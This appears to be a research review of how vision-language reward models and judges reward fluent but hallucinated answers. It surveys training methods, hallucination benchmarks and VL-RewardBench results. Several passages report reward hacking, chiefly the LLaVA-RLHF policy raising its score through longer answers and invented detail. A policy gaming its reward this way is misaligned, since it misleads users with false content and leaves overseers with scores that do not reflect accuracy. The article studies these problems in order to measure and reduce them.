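# Reward models that favour plausible but visually ungrounded answers

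## How a reward model scores an answer about an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. Developers train and test these models partly by using other models to score their answers. These scorers often give a higher score to a fluent, detailed answer that the image contradicts than to a plainer answer that is right. One part of VL-RewardBench, a test for such scorers, measures how well they choose between true and hallucinated answers.

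The problem is older than VLMs. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman on the phone. One captioning system, TopDown, produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone." Another, Neural Baby Talk, produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," although there is no bench in the picture. CIDEr, a standard score comparing a caption's wording with captions people wrote for the same picture, was 0.54 for the true caption and 0.87 for the false one. SPICE, a similar score, was also higher for the false caption. METEOR, another similar score, was slightly higher for the true one (0.26 against 0.23).

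None of these scores takes the photograph as an input, so the result is perhaps unsurprising. A modern reward model does, but this helps less than one might expect because of how developers build the model.

### From picture to score

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a VLM as having three main parts: an image encoder, a language model and a network that connects them. The encoder typically cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connecting network converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The language model then processes the converted picture alongside the question, much as it processes text. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the picture, the question and the answer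 so far.

Developers usually train the encoder on images and the language model on text before joining the two. They then align the two on images with captions, and fine-tune the result on instructions and questions about images. So the language model has already learned strong associations between words before it is joined to the encoder. Rohrbach and colleagues found such associations affecting an older captioning system, which wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a plate with no fork. A model that predicted objects from the image alone listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while one that predicted the last word from the preceding words alone ranked "fork" first.

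To improve a VLM's answers, developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question about the same image, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. If people mark the pairs and the VLM is then trained to raise a score fitted to their choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a model marks them, it is called AI feedback. AI feedback scales far more easily, but the scores inherit the labelling model's blind spots, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out. In both cases the mark records which answer was preferred but not why, so a labeller who liked the bench caption for its detail leaves the same record as one who never checked for a bench.

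A reward model turns these marks into numbers. Developers typically start from a VLM and change its output from words to a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula then connects scores to choices. For answers A and B to the same question about the same image:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

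−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over all the pairs. The loss contains no term for truth, and no term for the image either. The image enters only as one of the inputs to r. If length and fluency already predict most of the labellers' choices, the fit can reach a low loss while making little use of the picture.

### Training on the score

The policy is the model in training, the one whose answers the reward model scores. In the standard form of RLHF it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise

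average score − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but puts the policy's own probabilities where the scores were:

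−log σ( β · log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) )

Minimising this loss raises the policy's odds of writing the preferred answer, A, rather than the rejected answer, B, relative to the frozen copy's odds.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the scorer and has the policy write several answers to one prompt. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

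Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The scorer in GRPO can be a judge instead of the kind of reward model described so far, which *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) calls discriminative. A discriminative model reads the image, the question and one answer, and outputs a number with no explanation. A judge is a general VLM prompted or trained to score or compare answers in words, and it serves as a reward model whenever training uses its verdicts. *MSRL* describes a recent shift toward judges, which can reason in writing before they decide. But comparisons of answers about images are scarce, and the judge in *MSRL* first learned from about 400,000 comparisons of text answers, with its image encoder frozen.

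Having a reward model write out its reasoning may partly correct scores that ignore the image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained a reward model to assess semantic accuracy, factual correctness and clarity before choosing the better answer, and its choices became more accurate. The GRPO stage of training gave one point for the right format and one for a choice that matched the label, but none for describing the image correctly in the written assessment.

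### When detail outweighs truth

A reward model that rewards accuracy can still prefer a false caption if it rewards detail more. Suppose it gives the short caption of the woman on the phone 1.0 for being right, and the false caption with the bench 1.5 for its detail. The difference is 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of σ(0.5), or about 0.62, that the model prefers the false caption.

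A 62% preference for the false caption can lead to a policy that writes it more than 99% of the time. Suppose, in this invented example, that the policy starts out equally likely to write either caption and that β is 0.1. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, so the odds in favour of the false caption become e^5, or about 148 to 1. In a group with three copies of the true caption and one of the false, GRPO gives the true ones an advantage of −0.58 and the false one +1.73. These advantages would be the same if the false caption had scored 1.01 instead of 1.5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

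Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues define it formally using a true objective, which developers cannot observe directly, and a proxy, which they can compute. Reward hacking occurs when optimization moves probability toward answers that do well on the proxy but worse on the true objective. The policy can learn to do this without any intention to cheat if false detail is an easier way to get a high score than closer attention to the picture.

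Rohrbach and colleagues found a similar effect in captioning systems. They compared two versions of each of five systems, one trained to imitate human captions and one trained further to raise CIDEr. The further training raised TopDown's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2 (on a scale where the single captions above would score 54 and 87), but it also raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Three of the five systems hallucinated more after this training, one stayed at 17.7%, and one improved from 15.4% to 14.4%. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also reports higher caption scores and more hallucination after training on CIDEr. Unlike CIDEr, a learned reward model can use the image, but the one in LLaVA-RLHF, the first RLHF experiment on a VLM, still missed hallucinations.

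### What counts as a hallucination, and how to count it

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Take a picture of one woman holding a black phone to her ear under a sign that reads "Bakery". Five types of error are possible:

- **Object:** there is a bench beside her.
- **Attribute:** the phone is white.
- **Count:** two women are talking.
- **Relation:** the phone is lying on a table.
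- **Text in the image:** the sign reads "Brewery".

Researchers draw these lines differently, and many file counts under attributes. The types also differ in difficulty. *HALP* (2026) reports average hallucination rates over eight VLMs of 11.9% for attributes and 7.9% for objects. Among the newest models, reading text has nearly stopped being a problem, at least on the usual tests. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, measured GPT-6 Astra at 98.1 on reading text, where people score 98.0. On counting it scored 82.7 against 94.0 for people, and on visual recognition 77.0 against 98.9. (These are scores on hard benchmarks, not hallucination rates. A wrong count is a hallucination, but a refusal to answer is not.)

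Three measures recur throughout the research on this subject. All of them test the policy, not the scorer.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, is the share of the objects mentioned in a caption that are absent from the image:

CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIR score is 1/3. A companion metric is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. The original version of CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object from MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and uses a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. CHAIR does not count wrong colours or misread signs.

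CHAIR also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Li and colleagues changed their prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the average answer from LLaVA, an early VLM, grew from 64 to 91 words, and its CHAIR rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. A lower CHAIR is therefore not enough to show that a training method reduces hallucination, because shorter answers can lower the score even if the model understands the picture no better.

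Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier test. The tester asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. The tester picks the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the image collection, or from those that most often appear alongside what the picture does show. The last option, the adversarial version, follows from their finding about pictures with a dining table. When the four VLMs they analysed hallucinated objects in these pictures, more than half of those objects were among the ten that most often appear alongside a dining table in MSCOCO. POPE also exposes models that answer yes too often. In the random version, LLaVA answered yes about 95% of the time, when the right share was 50%.

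In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked POPE's 500 MSCOCO images by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous (one "motorcycle" was a scooter). With corrected labels, the top-ranked model fell to tenth of seventeen. Many models already scored above 90% on both present and absent objects, which makes good models hard to tell apart. According to *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026), a common version of POPE now has 27,000 questions about images from three collections.

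AMBER, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, combines both approaches on 1,004 images with fuller labels. One part has the model describe each image and reports four numbers:

| Measure | What it gives |
|---|---|
| CHAIR | Share of mentioned objects that are absent |
| Cover | Share of the objects in the image that the answer mentions |
| Hal | Share of answers with at least one absent object |
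| Cog | Share of mentioned objects on a list of absent things that the scene tends to suggest |

The other part consists of yes/no questions about existence, attributes (including number and action) and whether two objects touch. Cover is a useful addition because an answer that names only one obvious object will have a perfect CHAIR, and Cover shows how much it left out. The 2023 results also show why a single number can mislead. GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%). It named more of what was in the pictures, with a Cover of 67.1% against 49.4%, and so had more chances to make at least one mistake per answer.

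These tests are old but still standard. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) used CHAIR, AMBER and a variant of POPE to evaluate a method for reducing hallucination.

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a recent figure on how often models hallucinate. GPT-5.2 hallucinated 22.5% of the time on the paper's questions about objects, attributes and relations. The rate in ordinary use would be different, because many of the questions come from benchmarks designed to provoke hallucinations, and newer models have appeared since. The breakdown is probably more informative than the total: 14.5% on whether an object exists, 23.3% on attributes and 28.5% on relations.

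## LLaVA-RLHF, a reward model that missed hallucinations

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), the first team to apply RLHF to a VLM, ran into this problem in their preliminary experiments. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, they trained a version of LLaVA on people's comparisons of its answers and named it LLaVA-RLHF. They found that the reward model was weak and sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the answers it scored. The experiment is dated, since its models had 7 or 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B) and the GPT-4 that graded them could read only text. It is still worth studying in detail because the pipeline was the standard one and the raters had clear instructions to put truth first.

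### From 10,000 comparisons to a score

Sun and colleagues first trained LLaVA-SFT+ with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They used about 98,000 conversations about images and another 122,000 questions and captions from people. GPT-4 had written the conversations from captions and object positions, without seeing the images, so some of them contained hallucinations.

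Twenty-eight raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then compared pairs of answers sampled from the model to create the preference data. The 10,000 comparisons cost about $3,000 ($5,000 with trial runs). Raters chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they saw a tie.

So the instructions were not to blame for any preference for detail over truth. The labels were noisy, though. Raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on a held-out set, and one person contributed 4,006 annotations, roughly a quarter of the total. One of the worked examples for raters is also wrong as printed. It concerns a cat on a couch, and the label says that Response 1 has fewer hallucinations, while the explanation underneath faults Response 1 for misplacing the cat's paws and calls Response 2 factual. (This may be a slip in the paper that the raters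 never saw.)

The reward model started as a copy of LLaVA-SFT+. After one pass through the comparisons, it picked the rater's choice in 65% of 500 held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues describe this as near the 69% agreement between raters, which is a little generous. At that level of agreement, a scorer that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater between 69% of the time, if the disagreement came from pure toss-ups, and 81%, if it were spread evenly over all the pairs.

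Finally, the policy was trained on about 72,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO serves the same purpose as GRPO, but it estimates the expected score with an extra network instead of averaging the scores of a group of answers. The penalty β for moving away from the starting model was 0.1, as in the invented example above.

### The same starting model for policy and scorer

The reward model was meant to catch the policy's errors, but the two models processed images in nearly the same way. The 13B policy and its reward model both started from the 13B version of LLaVA-SFT+. The 7B policy usually had a 13B reward model too, which took images at a somewhat higher resolution but had the same type of image encoder and the same fine-tuning data. In both the preference stage and the PPO stage, Sun and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (a technique known as LoRA)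 and kept the original weights fixed.

Consider a photograph from the paper that shows the menu of a place called Roly's Café. A person can read the name easily. Suppose the encoder can't make out the letters:

1. Fine-tuning on the correct answer teaches the model to write a name that it cannot read, which amounts to teaching it to guess.
2. The policy then writes a plausible but wrong name for a café.
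3. The reward model receives the same blurred letters, and the wrong name fits them as well as the right one does.
4. A human rater has marked the wrong name as a hallucination. The reward model can fit that label only through something it can detect, such as wording or length.

With enough pairs like this, the reward model learns to score style instead of accuracy, and PPO then trains the policy to produce that style. Sun and colleagues attribute the missed hallucinations to flaws in the starting model. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by scoring the same policy with a reward model built on an unrelated VLM.

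### Higher ratings, same hallucination score

The closest thing to a test is an ablation, a set of runs that change one part of the method at a time. Its two main measures were LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates the model's answers to around 100 questions, and the score is that rating as a percentage of the rating it gives to answers by text-only GPT-4. MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built for this experiment, averages marks from 0 to 6 and penalises hallucination. The POPE column below gives F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of present objects that the model found.

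| Training of the 7B policy | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF with added facts, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF with the 13B reward model raised the general rating on LLaVA-Bench by seven points but did not improve either measure of hallucination. Most of that gain came from replacing the 7B reward model with the 13B one, which also received higher-resolution images. The larger model was evidently no better at teaching the policy to avoid hallucinations. This is consistent with both reward models missing the same errors, but it could have other causes.

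Sun and colleagues blame answer length, writing that during PPO the policy learned to raise its score with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. They add that users and AI graders may like long answers, and later experiments directly measured a preference for detail over truth in AI judges. The explanation is credible, since LLaVA's CHAIR score also rose when Li and colleagues changed the prompt and its answers became longer as a result. But the ablation does not report answer lengths, so readers can't check the explanation.

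### Giving the reward model captions to read

The remedy, factually augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), gives the reward model text about the picture along with the picture itself, so it doesn't have to judge answers from the image alone. For general questions about MSCOCO photographs, the text is five human-written captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it is three written rationales for the right answer. Sun and colleagues trained the new reward model on the same 10,000 comparisons and supplied the added text during both training and scoring. The policy still answers from the picture alone, so users do not have to supply captions.

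The reward model can then check an answer against the caption's text instead of relying only on the image, which suits a model built around a language model. In the paper's illustration, the policy cannot read a restaurant sign clearly and guesses "American Fast Food." The caption names a Mexican restaurant, Javier's Tacos, so the answer gets a reward of 0.

Fact-RLHF also adjusts the score by fixed rules. When a question has a known answer, a correct response gets 2 points and an incorrect one gets none. An extra 100 tokens lowers the score by about 1.1 points on a general question and 4.5 on a request for a detailed description, but raises it by about 0.3 on a complex reasoning question. The 7B model also gained most on complex reasoning questions in LLaVA-Bench, going from 95.0 to 109.5, which means GPT-4 rated its answers above those of text-only GPT-4.

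With all of these changes, the 7B policy reached 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. The ablation does not separate the captions from the rules, so the gain of 0.3 on MMHal-Bench could come from either. The captions may not have made the reward model a strong detector of hallucinations. When Sun and colleagues used it to filter LLaVA's original training conversations, discarding 30%, 50% or 70% of them, the LLaVA-Bench score went from 81.0 to at most 81.8, and scores on the other tests barely changed. One explanation they offer is that the reward model was still limited.

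Captions are also scarce. MSCOCO has five for each photograph, but nobody has written any for most of the pictures people show a VLM. A developer who wants to train on screenshots or users' own photographs has to pay people to describe them or have a model do it, and the model can hallucinate too. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) examined detailed captions from an automatic pipeline with a verification step. They contained an average of 29.3 separate claims, of which 7.0 were judged false.

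Human captions are more reliable but, by design, leave out most of the picture. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) reports that writers were told to describe the important parts of the scene, skip unimportant details and use at least eight words. In the sample used by *A Glance Is All You Need*, MSCOCO captions averaged 10.0 words, compared with 171.2 for detailed human descriptions of other images. Five captions for an image therefore total about 50 words, many of them repeated.

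If none of the five captions for the picture of the woman on the phone mentions a bench, the reward model can't determine whether there is no bench or the caption writers thought it unimportant. If it treats unmentioned objects as absent, it will penalise true details along with false ones. Otherwise, it will accept an answer that invents a bench. Captions can help the reward model catch an answer that contradicts the main content of a picture, but it still depends on the encoder for small objects, background and fine print.

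### What an MMHal-Bench score measures

MMHal-Bench scores reflect both truthfulness and informativeness, so the rise from 1.8 to 2.1 doesn't by itself show that the model hallucinates less. The benchmark has 96 questions, covering eight types of error and twelve kinds of subject. One asks whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, when the photograph shows plain toast. Sun and colleagues kept questions on which the original 13B LLaVA hallucinated, which makes that model's score artificially low and every other model look better by comparison.

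The grader is a version of GPT-4 that cannot see the picture. It reads the question, a list of objects in the image, an answer written by a person and the answer to be graded. Its marks work as follows:

| Informativeness | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Very informative, with good analysis | 6 | 2 |
| Very informative | 5 | 2 |
| Somewhat informative | 4 | 1 |
| Not informative | 3 | 0 |

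An answer that avoids the question gets 3, one point more than a detailed description with one mistake. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well, so in the 2023 version they recommend using MMHal-Bench together with LLaVA-Bench.

The scale also allows the average to rise while the number of hallucinations stays the same, as happened here. Between LLaVA-SFT+ and the final LLaVA-RLHF, the 7B model's score rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but the share of its answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68%. For the 13B model, the score rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the share from 55% to 57%. On 96 questions, these changes in share amount to one or two answers, so the hallucination rate probably did not move and the answers became more informative. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, cutting the 7B model's rate from 76% to 67% before any RLHF. These figures are hard to reconcile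 with the paper's conclusion that Fact-RLHF "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs." Ordinary RLHF may have raised the rate, in which case the added facts prevented some of that increase, but the paper gives no rate for that version.

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4, the grader, agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. They checked this on two models, the original 13B LLaVA and IDEFICS 80B, for which GPT-4 measured hallucination rates of 84% and 61%. A grader that always answered "yes" would have agreed with people roughly 70% of the time, so 94% is good but less impressive than it sounds.

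Later checks were less favourable. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) judged 79% of the MMHal-Bench items they sampled to be valid, and found a correlation of 0.75 between the benchmark's scores and human evaluation, with the newer GPT-4o as grader. For *RLAIF-V* (2025), human annotators reviewed 100 MMHal-Bench verdicts on which of two answers was better and agreed with 85. They agreed with 96 on another benchmark, where GPT-4 read image descriptions averaging 706 words. The questions also differed, but the result suggests that a text-only grader, like the reward model, is less accurate when the descriptions lack detail. Researchers have continued to use MMHal-Bench, including for *Attention Reallocation* (2025).

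Yu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF-V*, concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from the benchmark's incomplete annotations, and had people judge the answers instead. The judges found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, 70.8% of the original LLaVA's and 52.1% of those from LLaVA 1.5, a newer version without RLHF. (Yu and colleagues were testing a rival method, in which people correct the wrong segments of an answer.)

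LLaVA-RLHF did much better in another of their tests, which checks detailed descriptions of MSCOCO photographs for absent objects. At least one appeared in 63.0% of LLaVA's descriptions, 46.3% of LLaVA 1.5's and 38.1% of LLaVA-RLHF's. Part of the improvement over LLaVA must come from the better fine-tuning data. But Fact-RLHF should help most on this test, because its captions describe MSCOCO photographs and it penalises length most heavily in detailed descriptions.

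### The airport in Houston

Three evaluators compared answers from LLaVA-SFT+ and LLaVA-RLHF without knowing which model had written which. At 13B they preferred LLaVA-RLHF 49 times and LLaVA-SFT+ 11 times, with 36 ties. At 7B the count was 35 to 20, with 41 ties. The paper presents this as evidence that LLaVA-RLHF's answers were more helpful, and illustrates the difference with two examples.

In one example, LLaVA-RLHF improves on both earlier models. The models were asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, although nobody is riding it. Both earlier models named a gender, while LLaVA-RLHF answered that the image shows only a parked motorcycle and does not give enough information.

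The other example is a question about where a photograph of people with luggage was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, inferred from a slogan that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas." LLaVA answered that it was an airport, and LLaVA-SFT+ answered that it was the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF named the George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that a large sign "indicates the airport's name and location." The paper presents this as the more helpful answer.

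The slogan gives the city, but Houston has two commercial airports, Bush Intercontinental and William P. Hobby. Nothing in the reference answer supports choosing one over the other, and the slogan does not contain the name that LLaVA-RLHF attributes to the sign. The guess may be correct, since Bush Intercontinental is the larger airport, and the photograph might contain some other clue. On the evidence reported, however, the name is a hallucination under the paper's definition, which covers information "not present or implied in the image."

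A text-only grader would have trouble catching it. The prompt for GPT-4 includes the same photograph as a worked example, with the object list "Clothing, Luggage and bags, Man, Building, Woman, Person." Nothing in the list or the reference answer rules out Bush Intercontinental. The answer to be graded in that example says that the image does not reveal the specific location, and the prompt tells GPT-4 to count that answer as free of hallucination.

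## VL-RewardBench, a test of choosing between true and hallucinated answers

Sun and colleagues had to infer from the policy's behaviour that their reward model was missing hallucinations. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests for this failure directly. The model being tested gets an image, a question and two answers, and picks the better one. Its score is the share of pairs on which its choice matches a human-checked label, so guessing would give 50%.

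GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.5% on the hallucination part, choosing the false answer almost twice as often as the true one. This result is easy to overinterpret, because this part includes only pairs that four other models had all already failed.

### Where the pairs come from

The benchmark has 1,250 pairs: 749 on hallucination, 318 on reasoning and 183 on general requests. (The released version has 1,247.)

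The hallucination pairs come from three existing datasets, POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V. POVID creates a rejected answer for each good image description by injecting errors into it. For example, the rejected answer might be the true caption of the woman on the phone with a bench added. People supplied the labels for RLHF-V, and a model supplied them for RLAIF-V.

The general pairs come from VLFeedback, where GPT-4V chose the better answer, and WildVision, where users of an online demo chose it. For the reasoning part, Li, Wei and colleagues took college-level exam questions with images from MMMU-Pro and maths problems with diagrams from MathVerse. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them.

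### Pairs that four models got wrong

The general and hallucination pairs also had to pass a difficulty filter. Four small VLMs (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) judged each candidate pair three times, with the answers in random order. A pair was kept only if each model chose the wrong answer in most of its attempts, which left 3,785 pairs. Annotators then removed pairs with a wrong label, two wrong answers, a poor image or answers that differed only in style, leaving 932.

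The rationale for the filter was that a pair four small models all get wrong probably exposes a weakness common to VLMs. This seems right, but it means that a score on the benchmark doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary pairs. A judge that is right about 95 of 100 ordinary pairs would score zero on a benchmark that kept only the other five. When Li, Wei and colleagues ran a control with randomly chosen pairs in the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. On the actual benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2% and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 57.6%.

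The distortion is greatest for the models used for the filtering. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, all of which it had already failed. If its original mistakes had been random, it would have got about half the pairs right on a new attempt, so it must make most of these mistakes consistently.

GPT-4o-mini took no part in the filtering, but its score of 34.5%, far below 50%, suggests that it shares many errors with the four small models that did. A judge whose errors were unrelated to theirs would do about as well on these pairs as on any others. The score does not measure how often GPT-4o-mini would pick the wrong answer when labelling ordinary training data.

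### Perception or reasoning

Annotators recorded the type of error in 895 of the pairs. Of these errors, 59% concerned whether an object exists, 21% recognition (of text, positions, scenes or faces), 8% an attribute and 7% a count. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B on 80.9% of the recognition pairs. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at basic perception and less at reasoning.

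The comparison is not a fair one. The perception pairs had to defeat four models to get into the benchmark, while the reasoning pairs did not, and the same filter would presumably have raised the error rate on reasoning too. Even with this handicap, the strongest models did not consistently do worse on perception. GPT-4o scored 67.6% on hallucination and 70.5% on reasoning, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.5% and 64.2%. (GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on the reasoning part, having drafted its labels.)

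### Size, voting and training

Larger judges did better on the hallucination pairs. Llama 3.2 improved from 38.4% at 11B to 57.3% at 90B, and Molmo from 31.8% at 7B to 42.3% at 72B. Qwen2-VL improved from 19.1% to 32.8%, but some of that gain comes from the filter, which selected pairs that the smaller version gets wrong.

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped only the best judge, GPT-4o, whose average over the three parts rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. Between one vote and five, Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6.

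Voting may hurt because it amplifies a judge's existing tendency to be right or wrong about a pair. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five independent votes is right 68% of the time, but if it has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore cancels out random errors but reinforces systematic ones, and the filter had collected pairs likely to cause systematic errors.

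Training a model to judge made a larger difference. LLaVA-Critic, a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B fine-tuned on examples of judging, beat the original by 14.7 points when it scored each answer separately and by 9.2 when it compared the two answers directly. Separate scoring was 9.1 points better on the hallucination pairs, while direct comparison was better on reasoning. Even with separate scoring, the model reached only 52.9% overall, and that figure covers only the pairs for which the researchers could extract a score from its output.

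### Scores on the hallucination part since 2024

Several trained scorers have since overtaken the 2024 judges. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists two 7B reward models almost thirty points apart, with MM-RLHF-Reward at 50.5% and Skywork-VL-Reward at 79.8%. The paper's own model, VL-MDR, which scores an answer on several dimensions and weights them to suit the question, reached 75.2%. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 93.1% for Proxy-GRM, a judge that writes its own grading criteria. The most recent figure is 81.0%, from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026).

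| Scorer | Hallucination pairs (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5 | Li, Wei and colleagues, November 2024 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.5 | Chen and colleagues, April 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | Li, Wei and colleagues, November 2024 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5 | Li, Wei and colleagues, November 2024 |
| VL-MDR | 75.2 | Chen and colleagues, April 2026 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | *MSRL*, March 2026 |
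| Skywork-VL-Reward | 79.8 | Chen and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Probe on Qwen3-VL-32B | 81.0 | Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026 |
| R1-Reward | 85.7 | *Rationale Matters*, March 2026 |
| Proxy-GRM | 93.1 | *Rationale Matters*, March 2026 |

With 749 pairs, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. Chen and colleagues also include GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but use the 2024 figures for both.

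The top two scores are hard to reconcile with the judges' overall accuracy. Proxy-GRM scored 75.2% on the whole benchmark. Hallucination pairs make up 60% of it, so a score of 93.1% on those implies only about 48% on the rest, no better than guessing. The same calculation gives about 51% for R1-Reward. Either both judges are surprisingly weak outside hallucination pairs, or *Rationale Matters* groups the pairs differently from the split assumed here.

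Some scorers' training data may also include test pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 released pairs overlap with the RLAIF-V training set. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of those pairs right, compared with 60 to 64% for models not trained on it. The advantage disappeared on the other 921 pairs. VL-MDR's training data comes partly from RLAIF-V, RLHF-V, VLFeedback and WildVision, which are four of the five datasets used for the benchmark's general and hallucination parts. Its score could therefore be inflated in the same way.

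Li, Fan and colleagues' scorer does not have this problem. It is a probe, a single layer of a few thousand trainable weights that reads the internal state of a frozen Qwen3-VL model. The probe learns to score a caption above an edited copy that, for example, changes a red fence to a blue one. Its training uses no preference labels from people or models, and no images from VL-RewardBench.

### Whether a high score makes a scorer more useful

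Li, Wei and colleagues checked whether judges that did well on the benchmark were also better at improving a policy's answers. They used best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes several answers to a question and the judge picks one. They tested six judges with two policies, using eight answers to each MMMU-Pro question, and found a correlation above 0.9 between benchmark score and improvement. GPT-4o's choices raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 35.7% to 52.5%.

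Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relationship among their probes, and on captions they found nearly the opposite. They retrained a probe on the policy's own answers, using CHAIR's list of absent objects to label the captions. When this probe chose among 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than for the policy's default captions. The probes trained on edited captions brought no such improvement, yet two of them scored 66.9% and 68.2% on VL-RewardBench, above the retrained probe's 61.5%.

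Both results can be right. MMMU-Pro consists of exam questions, and the six judges differed greatly in general ability, which would help a judge on both the benchmark and the exam. The probes were more similar to one another, and the task was to avoid naming absent objects. However, CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measure, so the captions may not have become more accurate in other respects. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations would be safer testing a scorer on the policy's own answers.

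### Multimodal RewardBench

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) did not select pairs that judges had got wrong, which makes its scores easier to interpret. It has 5,211 pairs, 4,711 of them public, in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering.

The general correctness and visual question answering parts test most directly whether a judge can tell which answer is true to the image. The general correctness part has 623 pairs of long answers, such as detailed descriptions, where annotators judged one answer correct and the other wrong. The visual question answering part has 1,200 pairs of short answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. GPT-4o picked the correct short answer 87.2% of the time but the correct long answer only 62.6% of the time. The best judge on long answers,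 Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 63.5% of the time.

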